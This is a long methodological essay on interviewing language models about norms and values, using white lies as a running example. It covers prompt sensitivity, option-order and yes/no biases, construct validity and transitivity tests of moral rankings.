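# Interviewing language models about norms: methodological standards for social science

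## What studies that interview language models do

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model that a company has trained to hold a conversation. Since about 2022, social scientists and computer scientists have asked these programs the kinds of questions they used to ask people. They give the models survey questions about religion and family, moral dilemmas, and personality inventories, or ask them to explain a view at length. From the replies, they report what the model "values" or which rules of conduct it accepts.

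Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) review this work in *Large language model psychometrics*, the name the field now goes by. They treat it as a branch of psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, that measures models. When they write that a model has a value or personality trait, they mean "systematic response patterns" in its output, and do not claim that it has experiences or an underlying psychological state. They also think that a study that only gives a model a questionnaire and reports the scores has limited scientific worth.

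### How a chat model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Ye and colleagues write this as

P(x_t | x_<t) = f(x_<t; θ)

where x_t is the next token, x_<t is everything before it (the user's question and whatever the model has already written), θ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training has fixed, and f is the function that turns text and parameters into probabilities. The program picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. It can always pick the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding, which in principle gives the same answer every time. Or it can draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the draw is.

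Suppose a researcher asks a model whether it is acceptable to lie to a friend to spare their feelings, allowing only "Yes" or "No", and the model assigns a probability of 70% to "No" and 30% to "Yes". Greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable option, gives "No" every time. If the answer is instead sampled according to those probabilities, about three in ten fresh queries will give "Yes". If the researcher also asks for a reason, the model generates it as a continuation of text that already contains the answer. The reason therefore tends to support whichever answer was sampled, for example by defending kindness after a "Yes" or honesty after a "No". Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, in which case chance enters earlier, in the reasoning.

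The probabilities come from two phases of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of books, articles and websites, including much that people have written for and against white lies. In post-training, the company adjusts the model using a smaller set of examples and human feedback on its outputs, so that it follows instructions and behaves in ways the company approves of. Researchers mostly interview post-trained models because those are the ones the public uses.

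So the answers already reflect a company's decisions, and some companies publish their aims. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to answer most moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, with relevant context and "without taking a stance". The assistant should, however, state plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. In its published constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks for "professional reticence" about personal opinions on contested political topics such as abortion. A researcher who asks a chatbot a survey question about euthanasia and gets a balanced paragraph may have measured how well post-training worked.

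A model's answers also depend on its system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, often by the company that runs the chatbot. Users may never see it. The Model Spec gives an example in which a user asks, "Do you believe in affirmative action?" By default, one acceptable reply is that the assistant has no opinions on the matter but can present several perspectives. If the developer has told the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, the correct reply begins with "No" and argues against the policy. These are intended replies, not measured ones, but the mechanism is general. The model's parameters are the same in both cases, and only the text before the question has changed. Earlier questions in an interview affect later answers in the same way, because the model adapts to whatever its context contains, which researchers call in-context learning.

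### Norms, values, attitudes and opinions

Studies in this field use terms such as "attitude" and "opinion" loosely, although their meanings matter a good deal. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*, draw on social science to define an attitude as a durable orientation towards an object and an opinion as the visible expression of an attitude. In practice, they treat the two as one. They adopt an analysis in which an attitude requires an object, an act of constructing and evaluating that object, and an agent who does the evaluating. For a chatbot, the object is the topic of the question, the evaluation happens in the model's internal processes, and the agent is the model.

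That last step is the doubtful one. Ma and colleagues themselves point out that a model learns from text by an enormous number of people and may produce answers that mix their views. They cite a description of language models as "a superposition of perspectives". If that is right, a model's answers to different questions may come from different points of view, and the attitude may not belong to any single agent.

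They describe values as ethical and cultural beliefs that lie deeper than opinions and change more slowly. For an interview study, researchers can define a value as a standing priority that guides judgments and choices across situations. Someone who values honesty should be uneasy about padded CVs and flattering references as well as white lies. Such a study is meant to find out whether a language model has any values in this sense, so its wording cannot assume the answer.

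A norm, by contrast, belongs to a group. It is a rule about what the group's members do or approve of in a given situation. Social psychologists call a rule about what people do a descriptive norm and a rule about what they approve of an injunctive norm. The two can differ, as when nearly everyone in an office gossips about colleagues while agreeing that one shouldn't.

Someone who asks a chatbot about white lies might want to know whether people tell them, whether people approve of them, or whether telling them is right. A model can answer the first two questions accurately without having any values. Asking "Is it acceptable?" doesn't make clear which answer is wanted, because it leaves out whose standard applies.

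### The main kinds of study

The most common design uses closed survey items, which the respondent answers by picking an option or giving a number. An item is one question, however it is worded. Many researchers take their items from the World Values Survey, an international project that has recorded people's values and beliefs since 1981. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 earlier studies that gave models standard questionnaires or similar items. Nine of them used the World Values Survey, and 22 had the model choose a category or a score.

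For his own experiment, Libovický dropped items about income, health and personal experience, which models would probably refuse to answer, and made others less personal ("your life" became "human life"). That left 143 prompts, which he gave to four small open models in English, German and Czech. Each model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation. He then rescaled every answer to between 0 and 1, took the squared difference between the model's answer and the average answer in a country, and averaged over the items. On this measure, the gap between Americans and Britons is 0.009, and the gap between Germans and Iranians is 0.069. A Mistral model came closest to the American averages, at 0.022, which would place it about as far from Americans as some Western countries are from one another. With a different way of picking tokens, the same model's gap was 0.188.

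Other questionnaires come with a scoring key, so researchers don't need a human sample. The Political Compass, a web test, uses respondents' agreement or disagreement with a list of propositions to place them on an economic axis and a social axis. Giving the test to a chatbot takes minutes, and several groups have done so and published the chatbot's position on a chart.

Moral dilemmas present the model with a specific case instead of a general proposition. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a study of whether models are morally consistent with themselves, includes a dilemma similar to a white lie. A woman with late-stage dementia does not know that her husband has died, and the question is whether her child may lie to her about it. One model replied that "lying here can be morally justified", since the truth would distress her and she can no longer make use of it, provided that the lie is sincerely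 meant for her wellbeing and is the least intrusive way to protect her. The same model might well answer no if asked whether lying is acceptable in general. The two answers would not necessarily contradict each other, since the situations differ, but the two study designs would produce different main findings.

In an open-ended interview, the researcher lets the model answer at any length, asks follow-up questions, and then interprets the transcript. Asked about lying to a friend, a model might begin with the importance of trust, then concede that a lie about an ugly haircut is acceptable, and under further questioning distinguish that from a lie about a partner's affair. These answers give more detail than a rating from 1 to 10, but someone has to interpret them, and that interpretation becomes part of the measurement. Ma and colleagues describe studies in which a second language model does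 this by sorting the free-text answers into categories such as agree and disagree.

Audit studies test a model's behavior instead of asking for its views. The researcher sends the model pairs of cases that differ in only one feature and compares the responses. OpenAI uses the same logic to explain fairness in the Model Spec, with an example in which a user submits the same proof of Pythagoras's theorem for marking twice, once as Mike's work and once as Maria's, and the marks should be the same. An audit on white lies might have a user ask for help deceiving a friend about a bad novel, and vary only whether the friend is a man or a woman. If the model helps more often in one case, the researcher learns something about its conduct, regardless of how it would answer a question about equal treatment.

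### The model as subject, stand-in or interviewer

All of these designs can serve quite different purposes, which researchers often conflate. In the studies relevant here, researchers study the model itself. They want to know what it answers, how consistently it answers, and whether its answers reveal anything that deserves to be called a norm or a value.

Other researchers use the model as a stand-in for people. They put a demographic profile in the prompt, sometimes that of a real participant in the American National Election Studies, and ask the model to answer as that person would. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) recommends this approach for populations that are hard to recruit, such as executives, political leaders and historical figures. The model can also interview people. *Using LLMs to Advance the Cognitive Science of Collectives* (2025) lists this as one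 of five research roles for models, along with others such as annotating social-network data.

A model used as a stand-in succeeds when its answers match those of the people it replaces. A study of the model itself can succeed without a match, because whether the model answers like Americans or Iranians is only one fact about it. For example, a model could imitate Czech pensioners poorly and still give the same firm answer about white lies every time.

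Libovický treats each conversation with a model as comparable to one respondent in the survey, to examine whether a model's answers are related to one another as people's are. This is reasonable for comparing patterns. But a hundred runs of one model are a hundred draws from one set of probabilities, so "30% of runs approved" does not mean that 30% of some population approved.

### One question about white lies

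The question from the yes-or-no example, whether it is acceptable to lie to a friend to spare their feelings, is a good test case because everyone understands it, people disagree about it, and two of the largest AI companies have written rules that touch on it. Anthropic notes that many people think it fine to say you love a gift you dislike, but says Claude "should not even tell white lies of this kind". OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec also forbids white lies. In its example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks if she will ever forgive him, and the wrong reply is to assure him that she will. OpenAI has since reorganised the document. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents a version built on five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions line by line and, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026),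 judged the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old.

But both rules concern only what the assistant itself may say, so neither answers the question. Anthropic states explicitly that its honesty principles cover Claude's own assertions and are not about "how Claude values honesty in general". A model could follow such a rule perfectly and still tell a user that friends may fib to one another about haircuts.

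*TactfulToM* (2025) is a benchmark that tests whether models can follow a conversation in which someone tells a white lie and work out why they told it. The models tested did worse than people, especially at grasping the emotional motive. A low score shows a gap in comprehension but does not show whether the model approves of white lies.

Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot whether white lies are wrong. It replies that honesty is usually better, that small lies can erode trust, and that one can be kind without deceiving anybody. The researcher records the finding as "the chatbot thinks white lies are wrong," which could be mistaken in several ways.

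- The answer may have been a matter of chance, and a second run might have come out the other way.
- The wording may have produced it. "Lie to a friend" could draw a sterner reply than "tell a friend a white lie", and a demand for yes or no could force a side where the model would otherwise have set out both.
- She may have misread it. "Usually the better course" is some distance from "wrong".
- The model may have matched its answer to her. If her earlier messages complained about a dishonest friend, agreement was the easy continuation.
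- A system prompt she never saw may have told the model to be cautious, or to be wholesome.
- The model may have answered a neighbouring question, such as what most people approve of, or what an AI assistant is allowed to say.
- The reply may repeat something from training: a company rule, a stock paragraph from an ethics textbook, or the expected answer to a questionnaire that was in the training data.
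- The model's conduct may not fit its answer. Asked a minute later for a thank-you note about a hideous scarf, it might write that the scarf is lovely.
- One answer about friends and feelings may not extend to honesty in general, and "values honesty" is a claim about many situations.
- The finding may be out of date by the time anyone reads it, because the company has put a different model behind the same name.
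- "Thinks" may be the wrong verb. Even an answer that never wavered could be a regularity in text, with no standing priority behind it.

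## From an answer to a claim about values: the argument and its premises

The researcher who recorded that "the chatbot thinks white lies are wrong" inferred a lasting property of the model from one reply, and that inference needs six premises.

1. The answer recurs when she repeats the question in fresh runs.
2. It survives changes of form, such as new wording or another order of options.
3. It does not depend on who seems to be asking, or on what that person said earlier.
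4. It expresses endorsement: the model is giving a verdict of its own and not reporting what people think.
5. It goes with matching conduct when the model has a chance to tell a white lie or to help with one.
6. The model she studied is still the model that the name refers to.

Any one of these premises can fail while the others hold, and there is already some reason for doubt. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which models' answers changed with the framing of the question, and a study in which the values models reported did not predict their later judgments.

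### How much each claim needs

A study has to establish only the premises that its claim rests on, and many claims rest on few of them.

| Claim | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| "On 3 March this model answered 'No' to this question." | None of the six, only an accurate record of the prompt, settings and output |
| "This model usually answers 'No' to this question." | The answer recurs |
| "This model's stance is that lying to spare a friend's feelings is wrong." | The answer recurs and survives changes of form |
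| "It takes that stance whoever asks." | The same, and the answer does not depend on the asker |
| "This model accepts a norm against white lies." | The same, and the answer expresses endorsement |
| "This model follows a norm against white lies." | Matching conduct across runs, forms and users, whatever the model says about the norm |
| "This model values honesty." | Stable answers, endorsement and conduct, on many questions about honesty, and evidence of how honesty fares against other priorities |

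Every claim in the present tense also assumes that the model's name still refers to the same model. A researcher can avoid that assumption by dating the claim. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) do this in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* by describing their results as observations of particular versions during a particular period.

The largest step in the table is from one norm to a value. *Position: Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) argues that evaluators have concentrated on whether models reflect human moral priorities and neglected how models reason about norms, and it calls for tests that separate the two. A model might give honesty a high priority in general but misjudge where the rule against lying stops, for instance by condemning a fib told to get a friend to her surprise party. Another might judge every familiar case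 of lying correctly even though no general priority on honesty guides its answers.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have long faced the same gap between a score and a trait. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Saying that someone has the attribute means predicting, with some probability, how they will act in certain situations. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the property it is meant to capture. It matters most where no outside fact can settle the question. An employer can check an aptitude test against later job performance, but there is no definitive record of people's honesty to check a questionnaire against.

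In their worked example, scores on a test correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The claim that the scores predict sweating needs no further defence. But if a psychologist says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. The psychologist then collects more results and finds that the scores correlate at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at .68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. These results fit the anxiety interpretation but not the ambition one.

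Researchers assess construct validity by looking at several kinds of agreement. Reliability is a measurement's agreement with itself when repeated. Convergent validity is agreement between different ways of measuring the same trait. Discriminant validity requires that a measure not agree too closely with measures of other traits. Predictive validity is success in forecasting later outcomes. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, put reliability and validity on one continuum, from agreement between very similar methods to agreement between very different ones. Repeating an identical prompt is at the reliability end. Rewording the prompt is a little closer to a test of validity, and comparing what a model says about white lies with the letters it drafts for users is much closer.

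Campbell and Fiske's method is to measure several traits by several methods and put all the correlations in one table. In one of their examples, from 1930s data, schoolchildren rated one another on honesty, courtesy, poise and school drive, and a word-association test scored the same four traits. The honesty ratings were reliable, at .80. They correlated at .74 with the courtesy ratings and .78 with the school drive ratings, but at only .12 with the word test's honesty scores. The children seem to have recorded a general good or bad impression of each other, and their "honesty" ratings were mostly a product of the rating method.

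The same thing could easily happen with a chatbot. If a model scores high on honesty, kindness and loyalty in one questionnaire, it may only be agreeing with sentences that sound admirable. To find out, a researcher would measure honesty a second way, for example by having the model choose between two courses of action, and see whether the two honesty scores agree more closely than the questionnaire's honesty and kindness scores do.

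A correlation needs variation, which for Campbell and Fiske came from differences between people. Repeated runs of one model cannot substitute for different people, so the researcher has to look for the pattern across many situations put to one model, or across many models. Eight models are a very small sample for this purpose.

Hanna Wallach and colleagues argued in 2025 that evaluating AI systems is a social-science measurement problem. On that view, anyone who tests a model for honesty must define honesty before choosing the test items, then defend the link between the definition and the items. Johnson (2026) makes a more radical claim in *Measuring the Machine*, that a prompt partly creates the value it seems to uncover, so evaluators should report distributions of answers rather than single verdicts. Her advice is sound even for someone who doubts the philosophy behind it. A researcher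 can report a stance if the answers lean the same way across many forms of the prompt, but not if they scatter.

### Rival readings of a stable answer

Suppose a model says that one should not lie to a friend to spare their feelings, and gives this answer in every run, under every wording and to every user. The regularity still needs an explanation. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. It uses the term "facsimile problem" for the possibility that a model imitates moral reasoning without understanding it. Four readings of this consistent answer are worth testing.

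The model may be reporting a human norm. To test this, a researcher can separately ask it what most people approve of and compare that report with its verdict. White lies suit this test because many people accept them. If the model correctly reports that and still answers "No", it is doing more than reporting. If its verdicts match the views it attributes to, say, Americans across many practices, the reporting explanation becomes more likely. Its knowledge of the norm may also be more limited than it appears. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research, and the models' ratings then agreed significantly less with people's, though the size of the drop varied between models. Some of the original agreement may have come from recall of familiar test items.

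Another possibility is that the model is playing a character. Neuman and colleagues found that the self-descriptions of eight models were "strongly shaped by a conversational persona". To test for this, the researcher should change only the character. If a system prompt that describes a blunt, worldly assistant and never mentions lying turns "No" into "Yes", the original answer reflected the character. Telling the model to play a liar would show much less, since even an actor with firm principles can play a liar.

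The answer may also repeat a policy that the developer wrote, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules against white lies. *Governing AI through character* describes how Anthropic's judgments enter a model through the choice of principles, prompts, labels and thresholds. Researchers can test for this with cases just outside the written rules. Those rules cover only what the assistant says, so a model that was merely reciting them would be strict about its own white lies but have no special reason to be strict about white lies between two friends. Researchers can also compare versions of an open model from before and after post-training if the developer publishes both, though they mostly cannot do this with closed commercial models. Neuman and colleagues concede that a model may rank care and fairness first because of safety training, the prominence of such arguments in public text, or both,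 and that their ranking task does not separate these causes.

Finally, the model may have a disposition to treat deception as a reason against an action, even in situations that no rule or textbook covers. Evidence for this would be answers that change with the morally relevant facts and not with other details. UAB Reporter (2026), a university publication that interviewed Joshua May, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, gives the example of lying to one's spouse. People usually excuse the lie if it is part of a surprise party, but no one thinks lying is more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday. In the case of the friend with the bad novel, the model's answer should depend on whether she wants comfort or is about to spend her savings on printing it, but not on her name. The cases have to be new because, as May points out, the models have already learned the standard test questions and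 the commentary on them.

An answer can reflect both a company's policy and a model's disposition. People get many of their dispositions from rules their parents set, and a model might acquire one from a company's rule in a similar way. Evidence that the "No" came from post-training therefore doesn't settle whether the model has the disposition. That depends on whether the model extends the rule sensibly to cases the rule doesn't mention.

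Challenging a model to defend its answer does not settle whether the answer is its own view, because it could defend a reported norm, a character's opinion or a company rule just as fluently. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) put critical questions to models about specific steps of their moral arguments. The models defended the arguments well, usually adding qualifications without retracting anything, but they failed tests of whether their verdicts were coherent with one another.

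### Do models rank moral values consistently?

Researchers can test whether a model's moral verdicts are coherent without deciding which verdicts are right. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring moral competence by structural conditions rather than by comparison with people. Wasson and colleagues tested one such condition, transitivity, which requires that if x is at least as wrong as y, and y is at least as wrong as z, then x is at least as wrong as z. A model would violate transitivity if it judged lying to a friend worse than hurting her feelings, hurting her feelings worse than breaking a promise to her, and breaking the promise worse than lying to her. No ranking fits all three judgments, so the model could not have reached them by consulting a single ranking.

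The researchers took seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of the concerns behind moral judgment: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. For each principle they used one-sentence descriptions of violations, such as a boy setting traps to kill stray cats (physical care) or a US ambassador joking in Britain about the stupidity of Americans (loyalty). Each prompt gave a model two violations and asked for the number of the worse one. The researchers presented all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 for the five models from 2025. They recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as its first token instead of sampling answers.

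Because the choices are probabilistic, transitivity needs a probabilistic definition, and the study used three. P_xy is the probability that a model picks x as worse than y.

- Under the weak utility model, there is a single ranking such that P_xy ≥ 1/2 whenever x stands above y. Of the 60 sets, 36 passed.
- The high certainty model raises the threshold to 9/10. Only 8 sets passed.
- The general random utility model allows a different ranking on each occasion, so that P_xy is the total probability of the rankings that put x above y. 13 sets passed.

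The random utility model implies that P_xy + P_yz − P_xz ≤ 1, which is easy to check. If a language model always picks x over y and always picks y over z, then every ranking it could be using has x above z, so it must always pick x over z. A language model that picked x over z only half the time would violate the inequality but pass the weak test.

GPT-5.2 did best, passing the weak test in 10 of its 12 sets and the high-certainty test in 6. No model passed any of the tests in all 12 sets.

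The 36 passes are not due to luck. Only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 ways to decide 21 pairs (0.24%) fit a ranking, so random choices would almost never pass. But swapping which violation came first changed the ranking or the pattern of failures in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set from xAI's Grok model, physical care fell from the top of the ranking to second from the bottom. If the principles always appeared in the same order, a model that always picked whichever violation came first could even pass the weak test perfectly, and reversing that order would reverse its ranking.

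Averaging hid most of this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak and the random utility tests, and all four put physical care first and loyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from their separate sets. Google's Gemini passed the random utility test on its averages despite failing it in every set. Anyone who saw only the averages would have reported that these models share a stable and fairly human-looking moral hierarchy.

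A failure rules out a single ranking behind that set of choices, but the model might still produce one under other conditions. The researchers switched reasoning off because they needed the first token, and they leave open whether deliberation would add structure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the general point with a child who fails a test of understanding other people's beliefs only because she misunderstood the question.

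A model can pass the transitivity test without ranking principles at all. One that always chose the longer sentence would be perfectly transitive, and Wasson and colleagues call transitivity necessary but not sufficient. Human raters also judged the physical-care violations more severe than the loyalty violations at every level, so a model that put care above loyalty may have ranked the acts by severity rather than the principles by importance. The seven principles do not include honesty. Supporting the claim "this model values honesty" would require a similar test that includes lies, and even a good result would not show that the model endorses honesty or acts honestly.

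### The objection that only minds have values

Some critics hold that no result of this kind could ever be enough to show that a model has values. They say that valuing honesty means caring about it, so a program that cares about nothing has no values, however orderly its choices. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) states that if moral competence belongs only to agents capable of evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models do not have it. In that case, the premise about endorsement would be false of every chatbot, and so would the strongest claims in the table.

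The reply is that social science can work with a thinner notion of value, in which a value is a standing priority, seen as a pattern in behaviour. Political scientists already describe the priorities of parties and courts without supposing that a court feels anything. In this sense, a model endorses a rule if it uses the rule as a standard for its own verdicts and actions, which a researcher can check. The philosopher Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu similarly argues, according to KU News' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*, that AI lacks practical judgment but has a functional equivalent, which may let it form principles of action that take account of morally important facts. *Agentic Large Language Models* also warns against "anthropocentric bias", the habit of dismissing a capacity because a system does not achieve it in a recognisably human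 way.

The thin notion of a value must still exclude a thermostat, which would otherwise count as valuing warmth. It does so by requiring that a value show itself in unfamiliar situations and persist against competing priorities, whereas a thermostat has only one situation. Haas and colleagues want to assess moral competence to predict what models will do, establish appropriate public trust, and justify moral attributions. A behavioural notion is enough for the predictions, but it gives no grounds for praising or blaming a model, or for calling its "No" sincere. A social scientist who writes that a model "values honesty" should therefore print the definition next to the claim.

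## Question wording, option order and answer format

Before reporting a model's stance, a researcher has to show that its answers do not depend on the form of the question. Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's answer when a question is rephrased or reformatted without changing its meaning. Anyone who asks a chatbot about lying to spare a friend's feelings makes several choices that have nothing to do with ethics, and any of them can change the answer. She picks the words ("acceptable" or "permissible"), the layout (options on one line or two), the labels (A and B, or 1 and 2) and the order of the options. She also decides whether to force a choice or let the model say that it depends.

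Wording is harder to test than option order or answer format, because changing a word can change the meaning of the question. A model that judges "lying" more harshly than "white lies" may be responding to the difference in meaning, as a person might. Putting "No" before "Yes" doesn't change the meaning, so if it changes the answer, the model was not responding only to the question.

### Which changes matter most

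*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of seven kinds of prompt change on factual questions and value questions. The factual questions came from MMLU, ARC and CulturalBench, which cover academic subjects, science and cultural knowledge. The value questions came from the Political Compass, the World Values Survey and ValueBench. Models from four families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) had to pick exactly one option per question, at temperature 0, so that differences between answers would come from the prompt and not from chance.

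For each item i and each kind of change, they computed a consistency score:

C_i = max_y n_i(y) / N_i

Here N_i is the number of valid versions of the item, n_i(y) is the number of versions that received answer y, and max_y selects the most common answer. If a model answers "No" to six of eight versions of the white-lie question and "Yes" to the other two, consistency is 6/8, or 0.75. The table gives the averages and an example of each change.

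| Change | What it could look like | Factual questions | Value questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | "acceptable" becomes "permissible" | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | "choose one" becomes "choose no more and no fewer than one" | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Spelling mistakes | "friend" becomes "freind" | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Paraphrased instruction | "select an answer" becomes "which option fits best?" | 0.938 | 0.888 |
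| Labels | A and B become 1 and 2 | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Layout | two lines of options become one | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option order | "No" comes before "Yes" | 0.485 | 0.328 |

Across all the changes, mean consistency was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for value questions. Synonyms contributed almost nothing to that gap, while reordering the options produced a gap of 16 percentage points. A plausible reason is that a model can often identify the correct answer to a factual question wherever it appears, whereas a question about white lies has no correct option, so features such as position have more influence.

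The figure of 0.328 is hard to interpret without a baseline, and Kamal and colleagues do not give one. If an item has four options and the researcher rotates them so that each comes first once, a model that always picks the first option gives four different answers and scores 0.25. A model that answers at random would score higher, 0.53 on average, because some of its four answers would usually coincide. With only two options in two orders, the lowest possible score is 0.5. So 0.328 looks more like a strong bias towards certain positions than random answering, though the exact comparison depends on how many options and orders each item had.

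The researchers kept track of the correct option when they shuffled the options of a factual question, but they do not explain how they matched the options of a survey question, which has no correct one. If they compared letters rather than contents, a model that always chose "not acceptable" would look inconsistent because the letter for that option kept changing. The factual result gives some reason to worry. A model that answers correctly in a given share of orders must be at least that consistent, so a mean consistency of 0.485 implies that the models were right less than half the time, which would be weak for recent models from these families. The ranking of the changes is probably informative, but the option-order scores need a second study that publishes its matching rule.

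### The pull of position and labels

Other experiments leave little doubt that an option's position affects how models answer. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey. They shuffled the contents of the options while keeping the labels in alphabetical order, and measured how far each model's rate of choosing "A" differed from an even share. Every model showed a substantial bias. The answers of the base models, which had no post-training, were close to uniform when averaged over all orders.

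In a randomised study, shuffling the options stops position from favouring one answer, but it does not give the model a stance it lacks. A model that always picks the first option will, after shuffling, choose "acceptable" half the time and "not acceptable" half the time, which could be mistaken for a finely balanced view of white lies. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to compare the answers in each order before averaging them.

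More recent models have often favoured options near the end of the list. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, found that every model they tested favoured the last option. Larger models were more robust, but paraphrases and combinations of changes still altered their answers. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), which had models answer as members of social groups, reversing the response scale shifted the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, again towards later options. On Libovický's squared-difference measure, a uniform shift of 0.20 equals 0.04, more than four times the gap between Americans and Britons. People also show order effects, but these are usually modest.

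Option labels can change a model's judgments even when the order stays the same. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined earlier studies that had asked models to choose between two moral cases. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered the judgments, and Oh and Demberg concluded that the earlier findings did not stand.

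Running an item in more than one form takes little extra effort. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), a comparison of how people and models rate short fictional cases, uses each rating scale twice, once with the verbal labels reversed and the numbers left in place. *QSTN* (2025) describes software that automates such checks by reversing the options, changing the labels, rewording the question or removing the "don't know" option.

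### Forced choice

Many researchers remove that last option, or never offer it, because chatbots often avoid taking a side when they can. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 earlier studies that had given models the Political Compass, and 10 of them used prompts designed to make the model pick one of the test's four options. Some of the researchers justified this as a way to uncover the model's real leanings.

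To test the effect of pressure to choose, Röttger and colleagues first gave ten models the test's 62 propositions with the usual options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", without telling them to pick one. Four of the models, including three versions of GPT, never gave a valid answer. The most compliant, a Mistral model, gave one 75.8% of the time. The researchers then added increasingly forceful instructions, ending with a claim that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die unless the model chose. The GPT-3.5 models mostly complied, the GPT-4 models almost never did, and the Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt included the threats. A study's results could therefore depend on which models complied with its particular form of pressure.

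Two of the models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral, also wrote longer pieces, such as blog posts, in which they had to agree or disagree clearly. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in the longer text, and Mistral did the same with 23. No proposition moved in the opposite direction. Random instability would have produced changes both ways, so the multiple-choice format itself seems to have encouraged agreement. Small wording differences also mattered. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view".

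These models are long out of date, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The problem of inference remains, because if a model takes a side only when instructed to, its answer shows how it behaves under that instruction. Sometimes that is what the researcher wants to know. A forced-choice test resembles a job in which a model must approve or reject every post, but not a conversation in which someone asks for advice about a friend's feelings. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend making claims about particular settings rather than about a model's opinions in general.

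### When "yes" and "no" pull on the answer

Models can favour one answer even to yes-or-no questions, which have no scale and hardly any layout. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. In their second study, with 474 participants, most of the models leaned towards "no" on moral dilemmas, whichever course of action the question described, and people did not. Such a model could advise against telling a friend that her novel is good and, asked separately, against telling her that it is bad. The third study, with 491 participants, found the same bias with everyday dilemmas. According to the news site 404 Media, the researchers modelled these on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

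A model that leans towards "no" may be biased towards the word itself, towards the position where the word appears, or towards rejecting whatever the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tried to separate these causes using about 1.35 million queries. Ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families answered questions about twenty dilemmas. In each dilemma, one option did harm or broke a moral rule for the greater good, and the other kept to the rule. Some models ran with several reasoning settings, which made 23 configurations in total. Every query was a fresh conversation at temperature 1.

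The basic tool is the flip pair, two versions of a question that differ in one respect. Applied to white lies, the first version asks, "Do you approve of lying to a friend to spare their feelings?" and the second asks, "Do you oppose" it. A "yes" to the first favours the lie, and so does a "no" to the second. Let p+ be the probability of an answer that favours the lie when "yes" favours it, and p− the probability of such an answer when "no" favours it. Then

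z = p+ + p− − 1

b = p+ − p−

The first quantity, z, estimates the model's stance, from −1 (always against the lie) to +1 (always for it). The second, b, measures how much the form biases the answers, here towards "yes" if positive and "no" if negative.

Suppose a model says "yes" to "Do you approve?" 30% of the time, so p+ is 0.30. It says "yes" to "Do you oppose?" 20% of the time and "no" 80% of the time, so p− is 0.80. The stance is z = 0.30 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.10, and the pull is b = 0.30 − 0.80 = −0.50.

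| Respondent | "Yes" to "approve?" | "Yes" to "oppose?" | p+ | p− | z | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model in the example | 30% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| Always against the lie | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
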